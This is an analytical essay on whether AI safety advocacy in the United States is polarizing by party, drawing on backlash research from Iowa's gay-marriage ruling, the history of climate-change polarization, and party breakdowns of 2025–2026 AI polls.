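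Charles Anthony Smith, one of the researchers, concluded in the UC Irvine release *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* that minorities should demand their rights "without hesitation". AI safety advocates cannot simply adopt this advice. Bishin and colleagues attribute the lack of backlash partly to how hard it is to change opinions people have already formed, and by 2013 most Americans had an opinion on gay marriage. Fewer people have a settled view on testing AI models, so public opinion on it may move more easily, in either direction.

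### Who led the opposition in Iowa

Bishin and colleagues attribute the ballot measures and the defeated politicians to elite-led mobilization rather than to the public turning against gay rights. By elites they mean people with power or influence, from national donors and heads of organizations to state strategists and local pastors. These elites already oppose the cause and use its advances to raise money, gain attention and rouse voters who share their views, without needing to change anyone's opinion.

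Bishin and colleagues tested the theory on a case that journalists had widely described as backlash. In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court legalized gay marriage, which only about 27% of the public supported. In November 2010 three of the justices lost their retention elections, in which voters decide whether a judge stays in office. They were the first to lose in the 48 years Iowa had held these elections.

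Mass backlash should produce many small donations, mostly from Iowans, since the ruling applied only to them. Elite-led mobilization should produce a few large donations, often from national organizations in other states. The campaign against the justices received six contributions, and almost none of the money came from Iowa. Two candidates who challenged incumbents in the same election had much broader support.

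| Iowa, 2010 | Contributors | Average contribution | Share of money from Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against the justices | 6 | about $165,000 | 1% |
| Roxanne Conlin, for US Senate | 1,623 | $2,251 | 60% |
| Terry Branstad, for governor | 13,995 | $630 | 76% |

The comparison with Conlin exaggerates the difference, because federal law limits donations to Senate candidates but not to independent groups. Campaigns against judges in other states are a fairer comparison. Contributions to those campaigns averaged $42,557, while contributions to Iowa's 2010 and 2012 campaigns together averaged almost $100,000.

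The timing also suggests that elites led the campaign. It started in August 2010, sixteen months after the ruling, when Bob Vander Plaats began organizing against the justices after losing the Republican primary for governor. The retention vote was on the back of the ballot, and advertisements and automated calls told religious conservatives to turn it over. About 40% of people who voted for governor in 2002 skipped the retention vote on one of the justices, Michael Streit, compared with about 13% in 2010. The drop was larger in counties with more evangelicals and had no clear relation to overall turnout. Meanwhile, support for gay marriage rose from 26.8% before the ruling to about 36% by March 2011.

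The opinion figures are the best evidence against mass backlash. The turnout analysis is weaker, because an angry voter might have gone to the polls for the governor's race anyway, and county totals cannot show which individuals opposed the justices. A few donors paid for the campaign, but most people who voted on the justices chose to remove them. Most Iowans had opposed gay marriage before the ruling, so the organizers only had to get enough of them to vote. Opponents of AI safety rules have a harder task if most voters favor such rules.

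*Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, by Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, extends the argument to other disputes, including the 2015 defeat of an anti-discrimination ordinance in Houston. Even if the argument holds in every case, advocates may still have provoked the opposition. Without the Iowa ruling, Vander Plaats would have had no reason to campaign against those justices. Who led the opposition and whether advocacy caused it are separate questions, and assessing backlash over AI safety advocacy requires evidence on both.

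### Four tests for AI

Three possible explanations of the opposition to AI safety would each leave different evidence. Voters may have turned against the advocates, the advocates may have provoked organized opponents, or companies and investors may have organized to protect their money regardless of the advocacy.

| Test | Voters turned against advocates | Advocacy provoked organized opponents | Opponents would have organized anyway |
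|---|---|---|---|
| Did opposition follow advocacy gains or business exposure? | Public support falls after a prominent campaign or new law | Spending rises after safety bills advance, mainly where they advance | Spending follows investment, even where advocates are weak |
| Did voters move, or only organizations? | Support falls and stays down, before party leaders take sides | Support holds while organizations mobilize | Support holds while organizations mobilize |
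| Did moderate demands draw the same attack as extreme ones? | Voters reject extreme demands but accept moderate ones | Opponents leave moderate bills alone until advocates make extreme demands | Opponents fight any costly rule, however moderate its supporters |
| Would opponents have organized to protect investment? | No broad public opposition appears without the advocacy | The same investors stay out of politics when nobody proposes safety rules | The same investors organize against other threats to their business |

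Timing is the easiest test to apply but also the easiest to misread, because a safety bill that advances is both a success for advocates and a threat to companies, and investment in AI grew during the same years as the advocacy. More useful tests would separate the effect of advocacy from that of companies' commercial interests. One could compare states that have a large AI industry and no safety bill with states that have a bill and little industry, or look at how companies responded to costly bills that safety advocates had no part in. California is a poor test because it has both a large AI industry and the advocates who promoted SB 1047, the safety bill that its governor vetoed in 2024.

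Researchers need to ask the same survey question repeatedly, before and after the advocacy, to see whether voters' views changed. They also need to know who changed first. Bishin and colleagues cite a study in which attitudes toward transgender people changed as party leaders polarized. Researchers who surveyed people only at the end could have mistaken that change for mass backlash. Organizations can also mobilize voters without a party leader's help. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) argues from Senate elections that opposing voters mobilize when countermovement organizations present a movement's possible victory as a threat to them. Donations are weaker evidence of public opinion on AI than they were in Iowa, because super PACs rely on large donors whatever the public thinks. The main committees on both sides of the AI dispute have such donors.

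The Bores race counts against the idea that opponents object only to extreme demands. Bores's New York law was among the milder measures, but Leading the Future's affiliate still spent heavily to defeat him. However, this is a single race, and companies have more reason to fight a legislator whose law passed than one sponsoring a ban that has little chance. A fair comparison would match bills with similar costs and chances of passing, some promoted with warnings of extinction and others with arguments about consumer protection.

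Nobody can observe what AI investors would have done without safety advocates, so the best available substitute is their conduct on other issues. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that was not a response to AI safety advocacy. This makes it more likely that the firm would have spent money on AI politics anyway, though perhaps less or later. Dated internal messages showing that investors had no such plans until a particular safety bill advanced would be evidence against this. Public explanations are less reliable, because opponents benefit from blaming the advocates, and advocates benefit from saying that the industry would have fought them regardless.

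## Climate change as a comparison case

American voters were only moderately divided by party over climate change in 2001 and are now deeply divided. Gallup recorded the change by asking the same questions for a quarter of a century. Researchers have used these and other polls to test several explanations for the growing divide, most of which could also apply to AI.

### How opinion split

*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analyzed ten annual Gallup polls, each of 1,000 to 1,060 adults. One poll question was whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The newest figures, from March 2026, come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

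| Effects of global warming have already begun | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 points |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others. McCright and Dunlap appear to have counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while Gallup's 2026 release reports independents separately.

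Between 2001 and 2007, the partisan gap grew mainly because more Democrats came to believe that warming had begun. The share of Republicans who believed this fell by only about three points. Between 2007 and 2010, the Republican share fell by 17 points while the Democratic share hardly changed. The national share rose from 54% in 2001 to 61% in 2008, so advocates who watched only that figure would have thought they were winning, even though the gap had nearly tripled.

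Opinion on the cause of warming divided even further. Gallup found that 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity in 2001. In 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%. Only 6% of Republicans now worry "a great deal" about climate change, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. In a March 2026 Pew survey of 3,524 adults, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal climate policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that this gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked about it.

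The gap between the parties was wider among people with a college degree. Across the ten polls, 79% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans with a degree thought warming had begun, compared with 59% and 40% of those without one. Among people who said they understood global warming very well, belief was higher for Democrats (79%, against 62% of other Democrats) but lower for Republicans (37%, against 44%). McCright and Dunlap found that these differences between the parties persisted after they controlled for age, income, religiosity and other characteristics. Cue theory predicts this pattern, but the question about understanding measured how well people thought they understood the subject, and someone who had heard many arguments against the science might also feel well informed.

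Some of the partisan gap on climate change may reflect a broader polarization. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party had become a stronger predictor of environmental concern in general, though the division over global warming was especially clear. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle 2011), a comment on McCright and Dunlap's article, likewise treated the climate split as part of a broader polarization. That polarization was already well advanced when AI became a political issue.

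### The 95–0 vote

In 1997 the Clinton administration was negotiating a climate treaty that countries were due to complete in Kyoto that December. On 25 July the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, the resolution declared that the United States should not sign any agreement that set new emission limits for developed countries unless it also set limits for developing countries in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not bind the president.

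The resolution's supporters disagreed widely about climate change. In the 12 June debate (Congressional Record, 1997), Byrd accepted that people were changing the climate and praised Vice President Al Gore's work on the negotiations. He objected that China would soon emit more carbon dioxide than the United States, and that factories would move to countries without limits, taking West Virginia's jobs with them. Larry Craig, a Republican from Idaho, then spoke in support of the resolution. He said scientists were still debating how much human emissions contributed to warming, if at all, and accused the administration of using "political science instead of real science".

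The initial sponsors also included Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and James Inhofe, a Republican whom McCright and Dunlap name among the leaders of the later attack on climate science. Inhofe could vote with Byrd because senators were voting only on whether to reject certain treaty terms. They did not have to decide whether climate change was dangerous or what the country should do at home, the questions on which the parties later divided. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the parties once agreed on climate policy. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws has the same limitation, since senators can oppose blocking state laws without agreeing on what any law should require.

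### Industry, think tanks and politicians

The best-known explanation for the split is that industry funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science. In McCright and Dunlap's account, conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians organized against global environmental rules around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Oil and coal companies helped fund the think tanks, which promoted a small number of scientists who disputed mainstream climate research. Journalists who felt obliged to present both sides gave these scientists far more attention than their scientific standing justified. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders promoted the same claims.

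The campaign is well documented, but its effect on voters is harder to establish. It had been running for about a decade when Gallup measured a gap of only 11 points. After the Kyoto conference, many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science and began advertising their environmental credentials, yet the gap widened. The campaign's doubts may have spread slowly, or they may have mattered mainly because politicians kept repeating them after many of the companies had stopped.

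Several studies do find that politicians mattered. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, by Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, compared changes in public concern between 2002 and 2010 with changes in the news, the weather, the economy and politicians' statements. Politicians' statements and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed those two, and publicizing scientific information had little effect. However, the study explains how worried the public was as a whole, not why the parties diverged.

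Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that the amount of political news conservatives received was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Tesler also used differences over time, differences between countries, and an experiment to show that opinion on global warming responds to ideological cues. The comparison with evolution suggests that politicians have more influence over views on unfamiliar technical questions than over beliefs people learned elsewhere, such as at church.

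Researchers disagree more about which politicians were responsible. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans were reacting against Democrats. They combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one starting in 1986, and used software to measure the political messages in news coverage over the same years. Skepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with cues from party politicians, especially Democrats. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, argues similarly that Republicans mostly heard about climate change from politicians whose party and ideology they disliked, and that conservative news outlets were less uniformly skeptical than people tend to assume.

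The timing of the Republican decline fits this reasonably well. Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007 for his work on climate change, and the percentage of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 46% in March 2007 to 32% two years later. But in those years a recession began, Barack Obama became president, and conservative attacks on climate policy continued. Democrats are also likely to talk most about climate change when legislation has a chance of passing, which is when Republicans and companies have most reason to oppose it. Merkley and Stecula tried to separate these influences with an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. An experiment can show that cues from the other party affect people, but not how much of a change over fourteen years they caused.

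In *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), the political scientist David Karol argues that politicians adjusted their own positions to please their parties' allies. Environmental groups had become part of the Democratic coalition, while industries that bore the cost of regulation supported Republicans. McCright and Dunlap also think that activists close to each party probably drove the parties' leaders apart. But environmental groups may have turned to Democrats because Republicans were already turning away from them. If so, the alliance was partly a result of polarization, though it could also have made polarization worse.

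### Dislike of the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies. In the first, which was correlational, people who expected climate policy to damage the economy were more skeptical of climate science. In the second, participants read a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed response. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the statement when the response was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market.

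The third study found a similar pattern for the health risks of pollution, where strong believers in free markets accepted the science more readily if the remedy suited them. The fourth, on crime, showed that the tendency is not limited to conservatives. Supporters of gun control were more skeptical that violent break-ins were common when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Troy Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

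Changing only the remedy produced a very large difference of 33 points, but participants answered soon after reading and heard no politician argue the other side. People can also reject a remedy without denying the problem, as Byrd did. Solution aversion alone cannot explain when the split happened, because binding emission limits were already the main proposal in 1997. It more likely made Republicans receptive to doubts that politicians and think tanks then supplied.

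Of the proposed causes, politicians' cues have the strongest evidence, because studies using different methods agree that they mattered. Researchers have not settled how much of the Republican change came from Democratic messengers and how much from Republican ones, and none of these studies divides the partisan gap among all the proposed causes.

### Where AI is similar

Strict AI rules, like fossil fuel regulation, would impose costs on a small number of companies and investors, who can organize easily, while the benefits would be spread across everyone. The severe harms that AI safety advocates emphasize are also mostly in the future, and nobody can say in advance who would suffer them, which makes them easy to discount. Even for climate change, where 61% of Americans told Gallup this year that the effects had begun, only 45% expected a threat to their own way of life.

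Experts have warned about both climate change and AI, but the AI experts are less united. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a major report in 2001 setting out the scientific consensus, and the partisan gap widened over the following decade. Broad agreement among scientists did not prevent polarization over climate change, so a list of prominent signatories is unlikely to give AI safety advocates much protection. Opponents of AI regulation can also cite respected researchers who doubt the catastrophic risks, whereas the climate think tanks had to rely on a small fringe.

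Byrd objected that limits in an international climate agreement would bind Americans while China kept growing, and opponents of slowing AI development now make a very similar argument. Both parties made Byrd's argument in 1997, so an AI treaty that exempted China, or that nobody could verify, might unite them against it.

### Where AI is different

Some AI companies ask for regulation, and Anthropic has paid for much of the campaign for it. This differs from the climate debate of the early 1990s, but the climate record suggests that industry support offers limited protection against partisan backlash. When many fossil fuel companies softened their position after Kyoto, they angered conservative activists, who continued their opposition without them. The AI industry is also divided, and the companies and investors behind Leading the Future can fund opposition without Anthropic.

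Visible incidents may matter more. The attack on Hugging Face had a date, a victim and a company whose models carried it out, while no single storm is so clearly the result of emissions. The climate evidence on dramatic events is mixed. Brulle and his colleagues found extreme weather had no effect on overall concern through 2010, although weather appears to have had some influence when later years are included. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in each of three years with unusually warm winters. An AI incident should be easier to attribute, but politicians can still disagree about whether it calls for regulation or better cyberdefense.

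Jobs are probably the most important difference between climate change and AI. Byrd could argue that climate policy would put West Virginians out of work. With AI, many workers fear the technology more than the regulation, so the jobs argument mostly favors restrictions. Concern about children gives conservatives another reason to support rules, one unrelated to environmentalism or effective altruism. But people with either concern won't necessarily support tests for loss of control, and a party could pass a child-safety law while opposing rules on frontier models.

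Republican politicians are also less united on AI than they became on climate change. By the 2010 election, skepticism about climate change had become a litmus test for Republican candidates, according to McCright and Dunlap. Byron Donalds, by contrast, had Trump's endorsement when he publicly disagreed with Trump on AI. Populist conservatives who distrust technology companies give Republican voters a reason from their own side to support regulation.

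### Predictions for AI

Each explanation of the climate split leads to a different prediction, so the comparison can fail in part without failing altogether.

| If this explains the climate split | Prediction for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and think tanks spread doubt | Republicans come to doubt the risks after years of messages dismissing them | Republicans remain as worried as before |
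| Voters react against the other party | Republican support for safety rules falls as prominent Democrats adopt them | Support holds through several years of Democratic campaigning |
| Voters follow their own party | If Republican leaders unite against safety rules, attentive Republicans move first | Attentive Republicans ignore a united leadership |
| People deny problems whose remedy they dislike | Republicans rate the risks lower after reading about a new federal agency than after reading about private audits | The remedy makes no difference to their rating |
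| Advocates ally with one party | Republican sponsors of safety bills disappear as advocates move closer to Democrats | Republicans keep sponsoring such bills |

Timing is harder to predict. Climate change reached the national agenda in the late 1980s, and the gap took more than twenty years to reach 41 points. If AI took as long, counting from the 2023 open letter, a gap of that size would not appear until the mid-2040s. It would probably appear sooner, because the parties are now further apart on most issues and voters are more used to following them.

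How fast the climate gap grew is more useful. It widened by about 3.3 points a year between 2001 and 2010, and by about 5.7 points a year between 2007 and 2010. If there was no partisan gap on AI in September 2026, when Trump denounced the advocates, and other Republican leaders then joined him, a ten-point gap would appear around autumn 2029 at the 2001–2010 rate, or around mid-2028 at the 2007–2010 rate. This estimate is rough and based on a single issue, and other Republican leaders have not yet joined Trump.

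Most polls in 2027 would miss the beginning of such a change. A poll of about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans has a margin of error of six or seven points on the gap between them, which is about how much the partisan gap on climate grew every two years, on average. Pollsters could detect the change earlier by combining several surveys or looking only at people who follow AI news closely. They should also report the parties separately, because early polarization could come from Democrats becoming more worried, as it did with climate change.

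A small partisan gap in 2030 would count strongly against the analogy only if party leaders had taken clearly opposite positions for several years. If Republicans were still arguing among themselves, cue theory would also predict a small gap. The analogy would also fail if Republicans became the party more favorable to AI regulation, or if a gap opened and then closed after a serious incident. Nothing comparable to either has happened on climate change since Gallup's series began.

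## What the public thinks, by party

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 70% of 2020 Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters expressed worries about AI, according to The Messenger's *Poll*. In Pew Research Center's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the parties were level, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. In most polls from 2026, Democrats are more worried than Republicans, in one case by 23 points. Majorities of both parties still say they want government to regulate AI.

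### The main polls

The most reliable polls recruit their respondents at random. The AP-NORC Center did this for a survey in late September 2026, which Labow (2026) summarizes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. ABC News and The Washington Post used a similar panel run by Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey, and Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) covers one that a Republican and a Democratic firm conducted for NBC News.

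Online surveys of volunteers are cheaper but less reliable, even after pollsters weight the answers to match the population. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the largest, with 5,154 adults. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports another, which Politico commissioned from Public First, a London research firm, not the American group that funds candidates. That survey grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote instead of their party. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one that YouGov conducted for the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

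Two of the poll sponsors are advocacy groups. The AI Policy Institute, which favors AI safety rules, published a poll in June 2026 (Cawley, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026). Demand Progress, which opposes preemption, asked about trust in AI companies in its survey (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025).

The table also includes Gallup (2026) on trust in business, a CNBC question about a pause from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, and the NBC exit poll from NDTV Profit (2026). A positive gap means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer. A dash means these sources give no figure.

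| Pollster or sponsor | Dates | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Tech Brew | June 2025 | US adults | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| NBC News, in Newsmax | 27 Feb–3 Mar 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Negative feelings about AI | 56% | 33% | +23 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | +22 |
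| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | Published Oct 2026 | US adults | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | +16 |
| Same poll | Same | Same | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| NBC exit poll, in NDTV Profit | Nov 2026 | Midterm voters | AI will harm society more than help it (two-thirds overall) | — | — | — |
| UMass Amherst, in Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | US adults | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | +12 |
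| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb–20 Mar 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| AI Policy Institute, in Cawley | Published June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | AI industry needs regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Same poll | Same | Same | Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 Aug 2026 | 5,154 adults | AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% | +5 |
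| Politico and Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| CNBC, in UA.News | Oct 2026 | Registered voters | Pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules (52% overall) | — | — | — |
| Pew, in Tech Brew | 2025 | US adults | Trust the US government to regulate AI | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| Demand Progress, in Common Dreams | Published Dec 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Trust companies to prioritize safety | 8% | 18% | −10 |
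| Gallup | 2026 | US adults | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Below 35% | 35% | — |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 Aug 2026 | 5,154 adults | Confident AI will act in the public interest | 44% | 56% | −12 |

In polls of about 1,000 people, the smallest gaps in the table could be due to chance. The polls also asked different questions of different populations, so the rows can't be read as a trend.

### Agreement on rules, disagreement about who to trust

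The parties are closest on whether AI should have rules at all. The AI Policy Institute also asked about loss of control, the risk that safety advocates emphasize most. It found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address it, and that 84% and 83%, respectively, thought companies should not build AI that poses this risk until they can control it. The institute is an advocacy group, so its numbers deserve some suspicion, but AP-NORC has no stake in the result and found something similar. About eight in ten adults in its poll said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with little difference between the parties.

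AP-NORC found larger differences on other priorities. Republicans were more likely to prioritize economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to prioritize limiting environmental harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Party gaps also varied by issue in the ABC poll. The widest reported gap was on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk of AI. The gap on people losing the ability to make their own decisions was only 13 points. AI seems to divide voters most on issues the parties were already arguing about, much as Jacobson and her colleagues found among state legislators.

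Republicans and Democrats also rate some AI companies differently. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap is just 1 point, even though the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. These gaps are points on a reputation score, so they are not comparable with the percentages in the table.

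Despite these gaps, Republicans are also wary of the industry. They are the group most likely to trust businesses with AI, but Gallup found that only 35% do, down from 41% in 2025. In the Demand Progress poll, 74% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

Some of the change in trust probably reflects who is president. In late 2024, while Biden was in office, the Rutgers project found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026 the figures had reversed, while overall confidence had barely changed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so a Democratic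 president could reverse these gaps again. That would differ from party sorting on climate change, where the gap kept growing under presidents of both parties.

### How wording changes the gap

The partisan gap on AI regulation may depend partly on how the question is worded. Rutgers found a gap of 5 points when it asked whether AI should be strictly regulated, while Annenberg found a gap of 24 points when it asked whether the government had done too little to regulate it. A Republican who wants strict rules may still hesitate to say that a government led by Trump has done too little. The surveys also differ in other ways, including how they recruited people, so wording may not explain the full 19-point difference.

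The partisan gap can vary even between similar questions from the same pollster, so quoting only one result can make the issue look settled or divided. The AI Policy Institute found no gap on mandatory safety tests before release. It found a 12-point gap when it asked about requiring a safety review before companies release new models, according to *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Penta.

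Naming politicians has a much larger effect. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. Another 24% of all respondents said the two would have done about the same. The gap on AI regulation was still the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Matthew Levendusky, who helps run the Annenberg research, said that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

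Poll results also depend on the answer options. In April 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans. NBC allowed people to choose neither party or to say that both were about the same, and only 19% chose the Democrats and 20% the Republicans. A July survey by Pew Research Center (2026) was closer to NBC's, with 51% agreeing with neither party on AI policy. The Fox result mostly shows which party people lean toward when they have to pick one.

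Support for a pause ranges from about half to two-thirds. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% were in favor and 16% opposed. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and that the systems could outperform humans at most tasks. In CNBC's poll, voters favored a pause until Congress passes rules by 52% to 32%, and in Politico's, adults favored a pause by 48% to 31%. The mention of experts may have raised support in the Verasight poll. But that poll was also more than a year older than the other two, and by September 2026 a pause had become a matter of political dispute, with prominent opponents.

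Questions about extinction vary just as much. In the Politico poll, 17% of Harris voters and the same share of Trump voters said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a "significant" risk brings the figures to 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters. The University of Massachusetts poll asked only whether AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans agreed.

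Loaded comparisons in poll questions don't always produce answers that favor the industry. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 question that asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, which is the opponents' main argument. Eight in ten voters, including a majority of Republicans, still chose careful development.

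Statistical adjustments can also make a gap disappear. Eichen and colleagues report that party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation after adjusting for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. Ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The unadjusted gap, which is the difference a politician would encounter among voters, was 12 points.

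### Before and after Trump's "hoax" posts

On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that he was exposing as a hoax the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He compared it to what he calls the global warming scam, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. The post was a very clear elite cue, and it tied AI to an issue on which his voters had already taken sides.

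No pollster appears to have asked the same question before and after the posts and published the results by party. The closest substitute is to compare results from two pollsters. YouGov asked twice before September whether AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 2026; YouGov, 2026), and AP-NORC asked a similar question ten days after the posts.

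| AI is moving too fast | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 68% | 56% | +12 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | +22 |

Trump's post can't explain most of the 12-point drop in Republican concern between the first and last rows, because 10 of those points had gone by July, seven weeks before he posted. From July to September, the Republican figure hardly changed and the Democratic one was 8 points higher. However, YouGov uses a panel of volunteers and AP-NORC uses a randomly selected one, which could easily produce differences of that size.

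The numbers show no sharp shift among Republicans after the posts, but a smaller change is possible. Cues can also take longer than two weeks to reach people who pay little attention to politics. The gap already existed in the July poll, before Trump called the warnings a hoax, so his posts cannot have created it.

The Politico poll cannot show whether Trump's posts changed opinion, because its interviews ran from the day before the posts to the day after. The ABC poll came later but has no earlier wave to compare it with. The best data could come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. If it asks them the same AI questions again, researchers could see which individuals changed their minds, rather than comparing one group of Republicans with another. They would still need to separate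 the effect of Trump's posts from that of other events that autumn, including Amodei's essay and the midterm campaign.

### How much the agreement is worth

Respondents can support a safety test without giving anything up. Few of these questions mention costs, delays or lost jobs, all of which would come up in a debate over a bill in Congress. Support is also weaker than the totals suggest. When ARI, an advocacy group, asked Republicans about federal testing that it described as Trump's own plan, 47% supported it strongly and another 30% somewhat.

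Few voters name AI as a top issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Echelon Insights (2026) found that 4% named AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, while 46% named the cost of living. A legislator who votes against a popular AI rule may therefore lose few votes over it, unless an incident or a campaign makes voters care more. Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face, and voters may have come to care more about AI since then.

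CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in November, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most Republicans opposed them too but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, even though the Republican president defends data centers.

Opposition to data centers is also poor evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because neighbors may object only to the noise, the water use or the electricity bills. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed a local data center, but some of them could be worried about their jobs or their children rather than about catastrophe.

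NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict data centers in local ballot measures. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, so it has a reason to play down the results, but its description is a fair objection to treating the measures as a national verdict on AI.

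Poll sponsors also distort results, mostly through their choice of questions. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch, which is hard to oppose. Both parties would find it harder to decide who checks that the switch works, whether the government may block a model's release, and what should happen if China has no such rule.

### Other countries

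The American pattern also appears in other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether they put governments or companies in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. This preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China.

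These choices and general support for regulation depended on how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was, while left–right ideology had no significant effect on either. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the issue out of party politics, but the ideology results pool all seven countries, so the average could hide a division in one of them. Ideology is also not the same as party. An American conservative may be no less keen on safety than a liberal in December and still follow the president when he dismisses the risk the following September.

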